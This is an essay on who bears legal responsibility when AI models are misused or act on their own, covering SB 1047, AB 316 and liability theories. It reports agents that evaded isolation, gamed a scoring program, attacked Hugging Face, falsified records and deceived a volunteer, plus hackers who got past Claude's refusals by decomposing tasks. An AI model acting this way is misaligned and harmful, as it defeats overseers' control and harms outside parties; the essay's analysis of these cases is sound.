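A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them, whereas a bazooka is little use for stopping other bazookas. Anthropic relied on this defensive use when it announced Mythos Preview. According to Schneier, it decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly and restricted it to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could secure their products. This partly supports Ng, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, because whether the ability does good or harm depends on who uses it.

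To benefit, defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer that nobody has updated. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect that some older systems, such as those in banks and airlines, will not get repairs quickly enough. They think there may be "a few years of constant hacks" before companies get used to checking and updating their software continuously.

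Who gains the advantage during those years depends partly on who gets a capable model first. Anthropic chose who would get Mythos Preview first based on what the model could do, before outside companies had built applications with it.

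## Does it matter that an AI system can act on its own?

A hammer does nothing until someone swings it, but an AI agent, given only a goal, can carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. It chooses the steps itself and tries others when they fail, as the models that took over AISI's simulated networks did. If a toolmaker escapes blame because the attacker does everything that matters, a developer whose model carries out most of the attack seems to have a weaker excuse.

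An AI agent differs from older machines that run unattended because neither its developer nor its user sets its steps in advance. An engineer fixed every step of a dishwasher's cycle, and although the guided bomb in Ng's example steers itself, a person picked its target. How far this difference changes the developer's responsibility depends on what the user asked the agent to do.

### Who chose the harm, and who chose the steps?

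Suppose the criminal attacking a power grid directs every step. He picks the target, asks a model for code, reads it, runs it and decides what to try next. He is using the model much as a burglar uses a crowbar, and he could stop at any point. Hildenbrand's argument fits this example well. The developer may still have been careless, but since the model did not act on its own, its ability to do so adds nothing to the case against the developer.

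Now suppose he types a single instruction to black out the region and goes to bed. He is as guilty as before, and under the hammer argument the blame still falls on someone who deserves it. But that argument assumes that the toolmaker supplied only an object, while the attacker brought the plan and the skill. Here the model supplies both, as a model largely did in an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The agent might also choose worse means than the criminal had in mind. If he wanted only to extort money from the utility, and the agent cut off power to three hospitals to speed up the payment, he would be to blame for a disaster he started but did not plan, though it is less clear that he alone should be held responsible.

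Finally, suppose no criminal is involved. An engineer at the utility asks an agent to find out why a backup system is slow. The agent gets nowhere, breaks into a supplier's network to look for manuals and knocks the network offline. The engineer asked for something lawful, and unless she was careless about what the agent could reach, she did nothing wrong. No one else misused the model either, so the hammer argument, which places blame on the user, leaves no one to blame. A better comparison is a hammer whose head flies off in normal use, and Stanley would be responsible for that.

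Programs have pursued goals in unwelcome ways for years. *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, describes a system that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, trained to play a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score points by circling in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race. This did no harm because it happened only in a game.

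SB 1047 covered all three situations. The version that the California Legislature sent to the governor listed cyberattacks that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. It also listed harm on the same scale by a model acting "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", even if nobody had asked for the harm. The model's conduct had to be something that, if a human had done it, would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

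Under the phrase "if committed by a human", courts would not have had to decide whether software can intend anything, but they would still have had to decide what the imagined human knew and intended. If an agent wiped a hospital's records while clearing disk space, a court would have had to ask whether it was more like a technician who made an honest mistake, which would not be a crime of this kind, or one who knew what the files were and deleted them anyway. The best evidence would probably have been the reasoning that many agents write out as they work.

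Developers would also have had to report some autonomous behaviour before it did any damage. A reportable safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A 2025 California bill kept the idea. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* lists, among the bill's catastrophic risks, a model that commits crimes such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight", and one that evades the control of its developer or user.

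### An employment agency for criminals

In the online discussion where people compared AI products with chainsaws and bazookas, a commenter who supported SB 1047 imagined an employment agency that advertises very clever workers who will do anything a client tells them to, including help with crimes. The commenter thought the police would soon investigate, and asked why anyone should be free to distribute a model that can do things it would be illegal to hire a person to do.

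Another commenter answered that printers and laser cutters also do whatever their users instruct, and that their makers are not usually responsible when a user deliberately bypasses a safety switch. This is a fair answer for a model that someone directs step by step, but it is weaker for an agent, which can choose its own actions in a way that a laser cutter cannot.

The employment agency is an imperfect comparison because its workers are people. A worker who agrees to rob a bank could have refused, and the police can arrest him. His decision may also help the agency in court, because someone else's crime can break the legal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. Software cannot commit a crime in this sense or pay damages. If an AI agent takes the worker's place, only the client and the agency can be held responsible.

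An AI system's ability to act on its own seems to increase the developer's share of responsibility, because it leaves the developer with no one else to blame, but it is also possible that nobody is at fault. The absence of another culprit does not prove that the developer was careless, and the system's autonomy makes it easier for the developer to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If a developer tested its agent thoroughly and the agent then did something that no one in the field had seen before, the victim might have to bear the loss.

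Under a stricter rule from employment law, employers are generally liable for harm that their employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applied to AI agents, the rule would give most victims someone to sue, but not necessarily the developer. A business that gives an agent its daily tasks looks more like the employer, and the developer looks more like the staffing agency that supplied the worker. The Assembly committee also wondered whether the owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers do when an employee acts for his own purposes.

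The imagined agency also differs from most large developers because it advertises workers who will commit crimes, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse. The comparison is fair to a developer that knowingly releases a capable agent with no such training. Other developers are more like an agency that checks its workers' references and still sends a client a thief. Whether that agency should pay depends on how well it checked, which is much like SB 1047's standard of reasonable care.

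Animals may be a better comparison than workers, since they act on their own and are not considered criminals. The committee's analysis mentions owners of dangerous animals among those who are legally liable even if they were careful. That rule applies to whoever keeps the animal, and a breeder who has sold a dog is not liable in the same way. The developer of an open-weight model resembles the breeder once people have downloaded the model. The developer of a hosted model partly resembles both the keeper and the breeder, because the model keeps running on the developer's servers while customers use it.

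### California's rule: the AI did it is no defence

California settled one part of the question with Assemblymember Maggy Krell's AB 316, which addresses companies that try to avoid liability by blaming the AI itself. Governor Newsom approved it on October 13, 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". If the supplier in the earlier example sued, neither the utility nor the agent's developer could defend itself by arguing that the agent had broken into the network on its own initiative.

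The Assembly committee justified this by calling AI systems tools. It wrote that they are not responsible actors, so the only question in a lawsuit is "which humans (or corporations owned by humans) should be held responsible". Hildenbrand had also treated AI as a tool, but to argue that its maker should not be held responsible. Under the committee's reasoning, the maker can still be sued, as can anyone else who worked on the tool or used it. AB 316 leaves open which of them should be held responsible.

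The defence was largely hypothetical. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used it successfully. The one attempt it cited was by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried the same defence, but Air Canada was using a chatbot to serve its customers.

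The industry group TechNet told the Assembly committee that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error, and so risk imposing strict liability. Later, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Their concern about the wording was reasonable, because the bill then contained only the prohibition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill on September 2 to clarify the wording. Under the final text, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

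Under AB 316, a developer cannot argue that it isn't responsible simply because the agent made the choice, but it can still argue that no competent engineer would have expected the agent to behave as it did, or that the customer recklessly gave the agent all their passwords. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim, including carelessness in a negligence case, so AB 316 would do little for a victim who can't easily show what the developer should have done differently.

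### The incidents of July 2026

When the legislature debated both bills, the idea that an AI agent would cause serious harm without being told to was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, agents being tested did at least some harm of this kind at OpenAI and attempted more at the UK AI Security Institute.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, chiefly a research model kept for internal use. Two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts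 AI models and datasets.

No one had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to trick the program that would score them. METR concluded that they attacked the company mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that agents joined in even after noting that the attack was outside their assigned task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's scoring program did not run the check they were trying to get around.

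OpenAI called the incident evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the attack itself, but OpenAI's account also describes several human decisions that contributed to it. The company ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products. During an earlier training run, it had unintentionally rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which it thinks may have encouraged the later behaviour. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant that activity was. In a negligence case, a lawyer would probably spend more time on these facts than on the agents' motives.

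METR's findings have limits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR stated that all important removals were disclosed. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they described the agents as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated. A court trying to decide what an agent "knew", as SB 1047 might have required, could not take such records at face value.

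The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, and it stresses that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", a fitting name because genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

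The rate of ten runs out of 122, about 8 percent, is a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they believed it was all part of the exercise.

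In both incidents, either the agents' developer or an official evaluator was running them. No customer was involved, and nobody was trying to commit a crime. The incidents are therefore evidence about what agents may do by themselves, but they show very little about how often customers misuse models or how well a public product's safeguards would stop them. They also do not refute the hammer argument, because OpenAI was both the user and the maker, so blaming the user would still have meant blaming OpenAI.

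SB 1047 would have only partly covered these events. Its ban on using or releasing an unreasonably risky model had an exception for training and "reasonable evaluation", although a developer's other duties would have begun before training and continued through testing. Neither incident caused damage close to the scale the bill required.

AB 316 gives courts no formula for dividing responsibility between a model's developer and the organization running it, and the AISI case shows how a court might have needed one. Suppose the volunteer had approved the code, it had damaged thousands of computers, and the victims had sued in California, leaving aside the special rules on suing a foreign government. Neither AISI nor Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 model was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, could have argued that the agent did it autonomously. But Anthropic could have pointed out that AISI had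 switched off its filters, allowed internet access and had no monitoring designed to stop an agent during a run. AISI could have replied that it had reason to expect that a model trained to behave well wouldn't invent people to deceive a stranger.

### Is autonomy a choice made in deployment?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay on model safety Ng had relied on, argue against worrying too much about agency. They say that people and organisations decide how much autonomy to give an AI system when they deploy it. They think people can keep control of capable systems by fairly familiar means, such as limiting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. They also expect businesses to be careful, because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes to be worth using. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an agent acts alone because somebody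 allowed it to, and an inquiry into fault would naturally start with that person or company.

AISI's incident largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AISI chose to give the agents internet access and admitted that it had not reconsidered this soon enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave strangers alone. Some of its instructions also misled agents into treating the exercise as unsolvable within its limits, although agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. None of them tried to break out of the sealed environment that protected AISI's own systems. AISI is now restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, the kinds of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

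The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and apart from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions. Deciding how much freedom a system should have is of limited use if the system can take more. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI's controls were poor and that better ones would have held. OpenAI seems to agree, since it responded with stricter isolation and closer monitoring. But the incident suggests that models become harder to control as they become more capable, and that even a leading developer can fail to control them. The attack also harmed an outside company during testing, before OpenAI had offered the main model involved to any customer.

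The choice of model seems to matter as well as the setting. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. This is weak evidence that Mythos 5 is generally worse behaved, because one agent's campaign accounts for most of the total and less capable models may have been unable to do the same things. Still, the developer trains the model, so even a customer who carefully limits an agent's access relies on how that training turned out.

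If making an AI system autonomous is a choice, customers make part of that choice too. A shop owner who lets an agent pay her suppliers has decided to trust it with her bank account, and it is reasonable to hold her responsible for that decision. But she cannot examine how the developer trained the agent, and she may never hear about the tests in which it misbehaved. OpenAI's engineers had that information about their own agents and still failed to keep them off the internet, so it would be harsh to expect her to do better.

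## Can developers foresee misuse, and can they prevent it?

Critics of SB 1047 thought a developer was in hardly a better position than that shop owner, because it could not predict or control what strangers would do with its model. Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, wrote that developers could not possibly "predict every possible use of their model". She expected the bill to make them "pull back and act defensively".

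Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, argued in a letter to Governor Newsom that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do with their products", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. They added that developers could hardly certify outcomes without undermining users' rights, including privacy.

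The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) dates the letter to August 15. An Assembly committee passed the bill that day with amendments replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", so the members were objecting to the older, stricter wording. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent by an industry coalition after the change, acknowledged the amendments but argued that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". It reused the members' sentence with the new term, describing a duty to provide "reasonable care" that models won't create harm.

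### Every use, or a few grave ones?

In an open letter to Li, Gary Marcus pointed out that SB 1047 did not ask developers to predict every use of a general-purpose model, which he acknowledged nobody can do. The bill asked only for reasonable safeguards against a few grave harms, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks. Li had worried especially about "budding coders and entrepreneurs", but Marcus doubted that a company able to spend $100 million on a training run counted as "little tech".

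The version of SB 1047 that the Legislature sent to Newsom would have required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". This question concerns the model's abilities, which a developer can investigate without knowing who will use the model or what they will want.

Developers can predict general kinds of misuse more easily than specific crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who used AI while building an online shop for stolen payment cards, at a web address that imitated the French national police. No developer could have predicted that scheme, but it was easy to expect that thieves would use a model good at programming to help them steal data.

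The bill listed only a few categories of harm, but the last covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". Li's objection has some force here, because a developer can test whether its model helps people make a known kind of weapon but cannot design a test for a catastrophe nobody has thought of. A reasonable-care standard allows for this, much as the product cases excuse manufacturers for failing to anticipate remote possibilities.

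### What developers already test for

On May 21, 2024, the day the California Senate passed SB 1047, the British and South Korean governments published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release, taking account of "foreseeable use and misuse", according to the copy in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents. They also promised to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

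Senator Wiener relied on these promises when he answered an earlier letter from Lofgren. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill's core requirement was for the largest developers to perform the safety evaluations they had "repeatedly committed to perform". This is a strong reply to any company that signed in Seoul and then claimed it could not foresee misuse, but a weaker one to the bill's other critics, who had made no such promises. A company could also sincerely promise to look for dangers and still object to letting a jury decide whether it had looked hard enough.

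By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how they test their models and what they will do about the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The threats they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. SB 1047 also covered the first two.

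Some of the frameworks describe misuse in detail. OpenAI's rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's describes small groups with low or moderate skills carrying out complex laboratory procedures. Meta had complained that SB 1047 put too much responsibility on whoever trained a model, but in its framework it predicted who might misuse its models and how.

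The frameworks vary in quality and coverage. Cohere's concentrates on more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination. Only seven of the twelve companies commit to running tests that bring out everything a model can do. A test that misses an ability may be worse than no test if it reassures people. Companies can also rewrite their own rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists four new versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026.

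Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. METR cites OpenAI's finding that models such as deep research, its tool for compiling reports from online sources, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" before it added safeguards. OpenAI was warning about a kind of misuse that had not yet happened. By 2026, developers reported far more advanced abilities in their assessments of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

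### What a developer learns from testing

Stanley's engineers may discover by testing a hammer that its handle snaps in cold weather, but they learn nothing about assault, because everyone already knows that a hammer can break a skull. The developer of a new AI model often does not know whether it can find flaws in a bank's software until its staff try it. They then know something that the bank, the police and the developer's customers do not, while they can still delay the release.

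A developer may learn from tests that a model would help someone break into a power company, but not which of its millions of users wants to. Fertiliser makers similarly knew that their product could explode but not who would blow it up. They knew of the danger from long experience, however, whereas an AI developer may have to find out what the dangers are with every new model.

If developers were liable only for dangers they knew about, a company might do better not to test its models, because a worrying result would become the best evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed a similar reason not to look for dangers. SB 1047 partly removed this incentive by requiring developers to assess a model before release and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also protected employees who told the Attorney General that a model was unreasonably dangerous,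 even if their employer had broken no law.

A developer could still have chosen easy tests. It might have asked its model a dangerous question once and recorded the refusal, whereas an attacker would have kept trying. Judges would have found a weak test harder to spot than a missing one. A careful company would also have had a longer record than a careless one of problems it had found and risks it had decided to accept, and the state's lawyers could have quoted from that record.

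Common standards would make weak tests easier to recognise. In *We need to be able to sue AI companies* (The Argument, 2025), Kelsey Piper welcomed the prospect that liability would push developers to agree on what due care involves before they release powerful models. Developers' own frameworks are a start, but a company that writes its own standard has an interest in choosing one it can meet.

### What can the maker do after the sale?

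Lofgren's objection about control is harder to judge in general, because a developer's control over a model depends on how people access it. The table compares Ng's motor with three ways of using a model.

| Product | What the maker can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motor sold to a stranger | The order, if it sells directly | The sale | Nothing, unless the owner returns the motor | A defect, if the owner responds to a recall |
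| A hosted model | Requests, answers and patterns of use | Single requests or whole customers | An account, or the model itself | The model and its filters, for all users at once |
| An open-weight model used as released | At most, the number of downloads | Only what it trained the model to refuse | The official download, but not existing copies | Later versions, which users can ignore |
| An open-weight model that someone else has fine-tuned | Nothing, unless that person publishes the new version | Nothing reliably, because fine-tuning can remove refusals | Nothing | Nothing in that copy |

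Ng's motor comparison works fairly well for open-weight models that other people have altered, for example by fine-tuning, but it works badly for hosted models. The developer of a hosted model is more like a motor maker that could listen to every motor it had sold and remotely stop one when it heard someone fitting it to a bomb. Few people would accept that such a company had no control over how customers used its products.

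Control of a model can also pass from its developer to others. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can watch for abuse even though the developer cannot. If thieves steal the weights of a hosted model, its developer loses control of the stolen copy. SB 1047 would have required developers to report such a theft if it increased the risk of a critical harm.

### Monitoring in practice

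In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work, while the hackers chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

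Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned organisations targeted by the hackers and gave information to the authorities. It also improved its classifiers. A motor maker would probably have learned of the bomb from the news, and could have done nothing about the other motors the bomber had bought.

But the hackers had already stolen data by the time Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the hackers got past that training by lying about who they were and giving Claude tasks that each looked innocent on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor had described this problem of missing context, using phishing emails as an example. Monitoring can supply some of that context. No single request exposed the hackers, but their activity went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic could do this only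 because Claude was running on servers it could monitor.

The evidence comes from Anthropic's own report on an operation it caught, and outsiders cannot tell how many others it missed. The company has an interest in presenting its monitoring as effective, although it also had to admit that its product had carried out most of a successful attack. The report still made this kind of misuse much easier to foresee. After it came out, a developer of a similar model could hardly claim that nobody had expected hackers to use one in this way.

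After the campaign, Anthropic published a study of cyber misuse that analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September 2026 misuse report describes Russian-speaking spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, and criminals who stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. By then, ordinary criminals and even individuals working alone were using methods that had seemed remarkable in the 2025 campaign.

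In one of these cases, criminals stole several API keys, which are passwords that let a company's software use an AI model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking customers' identities does little to prevent misuse when the attacker is using a legitimate customer's key. The developer has to notice that the customer's behaviour has changed, but a business's behaviour may change just as suddenly when it gives its staff a new AI tool.

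Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and it credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the harm the models can do in cyberattacks. That may be right, but these models were also newer than the others, and Anthropic had restricted access to some of them, so criminals had fewer opportunities to misuse them.

### Refusal, and what it costs

A developer that hosts its own model can also decide what the model will do for different users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the public version of GPT-6 Astra will check code for weaknesses and repair them, but will refuse to write a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and adding monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. A small group of testers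 gets fuller access, which OpenAI plans to extend to more people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI had already made a similar distinction with an earlier model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol responded to only 1.5 percent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while a specialised version for approved defenders responded to 95 percent. Although a motor maker cannot sell a motor that works in a blender but not in a bomb, OpenAI can come much closer to that kind of control, at least when a request reveals what the user wants.

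Many requests do not reveal their purpose. The 1.5 percent figure is weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone who disguised his intent, as the hackers did with Claude. Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. Campus Technology noted that OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall but that its written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

Strict refusals also inconvenience honest people. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An engineer testing her own hospital's network may have to prove her identity before the model will help her, while a criminal might avoid that check by using a stolen key. Loosening the safeguards can reduce such mistakes, but it will also let more attackers through.

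Lofgren and her colleagues were right that control can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic's reports describe what the attackers were building, which names they used online and how they planned to make money. Any system that can detect this must also examine what other customers are doing. The final text of SB 1047 was milder in this respect than the April version, because it would have required developers to make a harm traceable only to the model, not to the user responsible, and only as far as reasonably possible. Even so, a court judging whether a company had taken reasonable care would probably have asked what its monitoring had detected, which would have given developers a reason to watch users more closely.

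The word "completely" weakens the argument in the members' letter. A bar owner cannot completely control his customers either, but he can stop serving a drunk man who is holding his car keys. Developers of hosted models have shown that they can refuse some requests and detect and block some attackers, but not that they can stop a well-organised group before it does any harm. A duty of reasonable care would not have required them to succeed every time.

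### When the developer gives up control

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these powers permanently. In his reply to Li, Bengio mentioned an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but Bengio wrote that "now the model is released and we can never go back." He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source who did not think openness was always good.

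Ng had concluded from much the same facts that developers should not be held responsible for misuse, whereas Bengio saw a reason to take more care before release. For the most serious harms, Bengio has the better argument. Engineers test a satellite thoroughly before launch because they can't repair it afterward.

SB 1047 partly reflected both views. It did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, as Marcus and Wiener both pointed out to the bill's critics. But it did require them to test, before release, for what other people might do to the model, and its definition of later modifications included removing safeguards and giving the model new tools or data. A developer therefore could not have relied on showing that the model refused dangerous requests at release, and would also have had to investigate what the model could do after someone removed the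 refusals.

Piper thought such cases were exceptional. She accepted that responsibility is less clear when a user retrains a model on his own computer, but observed that nearly everyone uses AI through the website or app of the company that "created and wholly controls its models". This is a good answer for common harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a teenager. It is less convincing for catastrophes, which might need only one determined user. Someone who expects Anthropic to close his account has a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors, if it is good enough. The espionage group had plenty of resources and still chose Claude, perhaps because it worked better than the alternatives, but that advantage may not last.

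Supporters of open models had reason to fear that duties based on control over a model would favour companies that keep that control. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) noted that Lofgren's group had emphasised the likely effect on open-source software. A developer that hosts its model can show a court its monitoring records and the accounts it has closed, but one that publishes its weights has no such evidence, so its safest course may be to stop publishing them.

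Li worried about students and academics who need open-weight models for their studies. The limit on the shutdown duty addressed part of her concern. The cost threshold did not address the rest, because universities rely on models that large companies choose to release, even though they were not training models nearly that expensive themselves. Open weights also let people use AI on their own machines without a company reading what they type, which is the interest Lofgren was trying to protect in her letter.

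One factor for judging reasonable care would have increased this disadvantage for open-weight developers. A court would have compared a developer's safety protocol with those of developers of "comparably powerful models", even if those developers released their models differently. Next to a rival that monitored every account, an open-weight developer might have looked careless even if it had done everything possible with a model that anyone could download. None of the four listed factors mentioned the benefits of openness, but a court could still have weighed them, as negligence law generally allows.

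Exempting open-weight developers would have let a company avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away. It would be fairer to judge each developer by what it could have done while it had control of its model. A developer controls a hosted model for as long as it runs it, but loses control of an open-weight model on the day of release, so it has to do most of its safety work on an open-weight model beforehand. It can test altered copies, keep some dangerous material out of the training data, or first run the model as a hosted service for a few months to see how people misuse it.

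If the tests suggest that altered copies would give many people the means to cause a catastrophe, keeping the weights private may be the only effective precaution. Bengio thought the public should decide democratically how much risk was acceptable in such a case, rather than leaving the decision to "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident."

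## Does the scale of the possible harm change who should pay?

A company deciding whether to release a model compares the money it expects to make with the money it could lose, but other people may gain or lose far more than the company does. Ng's prediction in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, that liable manufacturers would close down or make only tiny motors, is about the benefits the public would miss. His critics worried more about the harm the public could suffer, because a company that never pays for harm has less reason to prevent it.

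### Benefits that the maker does not collect

Suppose a motor sells for $40, and one motor in a million ends up in a weapon that does $10 million of damage. A manufacturer that had to pay for the damage would need to charge about $10 more per motor. Dialysis companies would probably pay $50, but some blender companies would not, and people would buy fewer blenders. Manufacturers would shut down altogether only if the average damage per motor were much larger relative to the price, or if a single claim could bankrupt them.

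A motor manufacturer that was liable for bombs built with its motors would charge every customer more, because it cannot tell which one is building a bomb. Blender companies would then pay for damage that their motors never cause. The developer of a hosted model can sometimes identify suspicious customers, so it could reduce its liability by turning them away instead of charging everyone more.

Developers also collect only part of the value their models create. If a programmer pays $20 for access to a model and uses it to repair free software that millions of people run, the developer still gets only $20. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes while collecting only some of the benefit, so the developer will offer less than the public would want. He thinks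 this matters especially for general-purpose models, because so many people benefit from them without paying the developer.

One of his examples is a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm himself, it would train the model to say very little, and everyone else who needed the information would go without it. Such a model is the closest AI equivalent of Ng's tiny motor: the developer would stay in business, but with a much less useful product.

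Ramakrishnan nevertheless calls the view that developers should never pay for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", and cites a post by Ng as an example. He prefers a negligence rule, under which a court can consider everyone who benefits from a model, including people who never paid for it. A developer that had good reason to answer the question about medicine would not have to pay. Ramakrishnan accepts that juries make mistakes and that lawsuits are expensive even for the winner, and suggests judges dismiss weak claims early.

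### Costs that the maker does not bear

Marcus accused Ng of being happy "to have society pick up the tab" for disasters costing half a billion dollars, like the factories that once dumped toxic chemicals. He joked that he would ask his insurance company to cover the first half billion dollars of anything stupid he did. The factory comparison leaves out the criminal who misuses the model, since a factory dumps its own waste, but the company's incentives are similar. If a developer pays nothing when its model helps someone attack a hospital, a test that might have prevented the attack only adds to the developer's expenses.

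The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks developers should pay for harm even when they have been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he compares AI to dynamite and a pet tiger rather than a hammer. If your neighbour's tiger bites off your hand, he has to compensate you however well he built the cage. Weil thinks that applying this rule, known as strict liability, to AI would discourage only models that do more harm than good, because a developer could expect to profit from the others.

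That conclusion depends on the developer being able to charge for most of the good its model does. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should reward useful work with grants, tax credits and prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer treated a particular request. A developer with a generous grant would still refuse to write code with both honest and malicious uses if it had to pay for harm from the malicious ones. To fix this, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine an agency that could run it. I therefore think the case for negligence is stronger for everyday misuse.

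Weil's argument is stronger on the incentive to develop new safeguards. In negligence cases, courts mostly consider whether a company took precautions that others already knew about, whereas a company that must pay for all the harm it causes also has a reason to invent better ones. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large known risk can itself be careless, even if nobody knows how to make the model safer. This covers reckless releases, but negligence law still gives developers less reason than Weil's approach to pay for research that no court would have expected of them.

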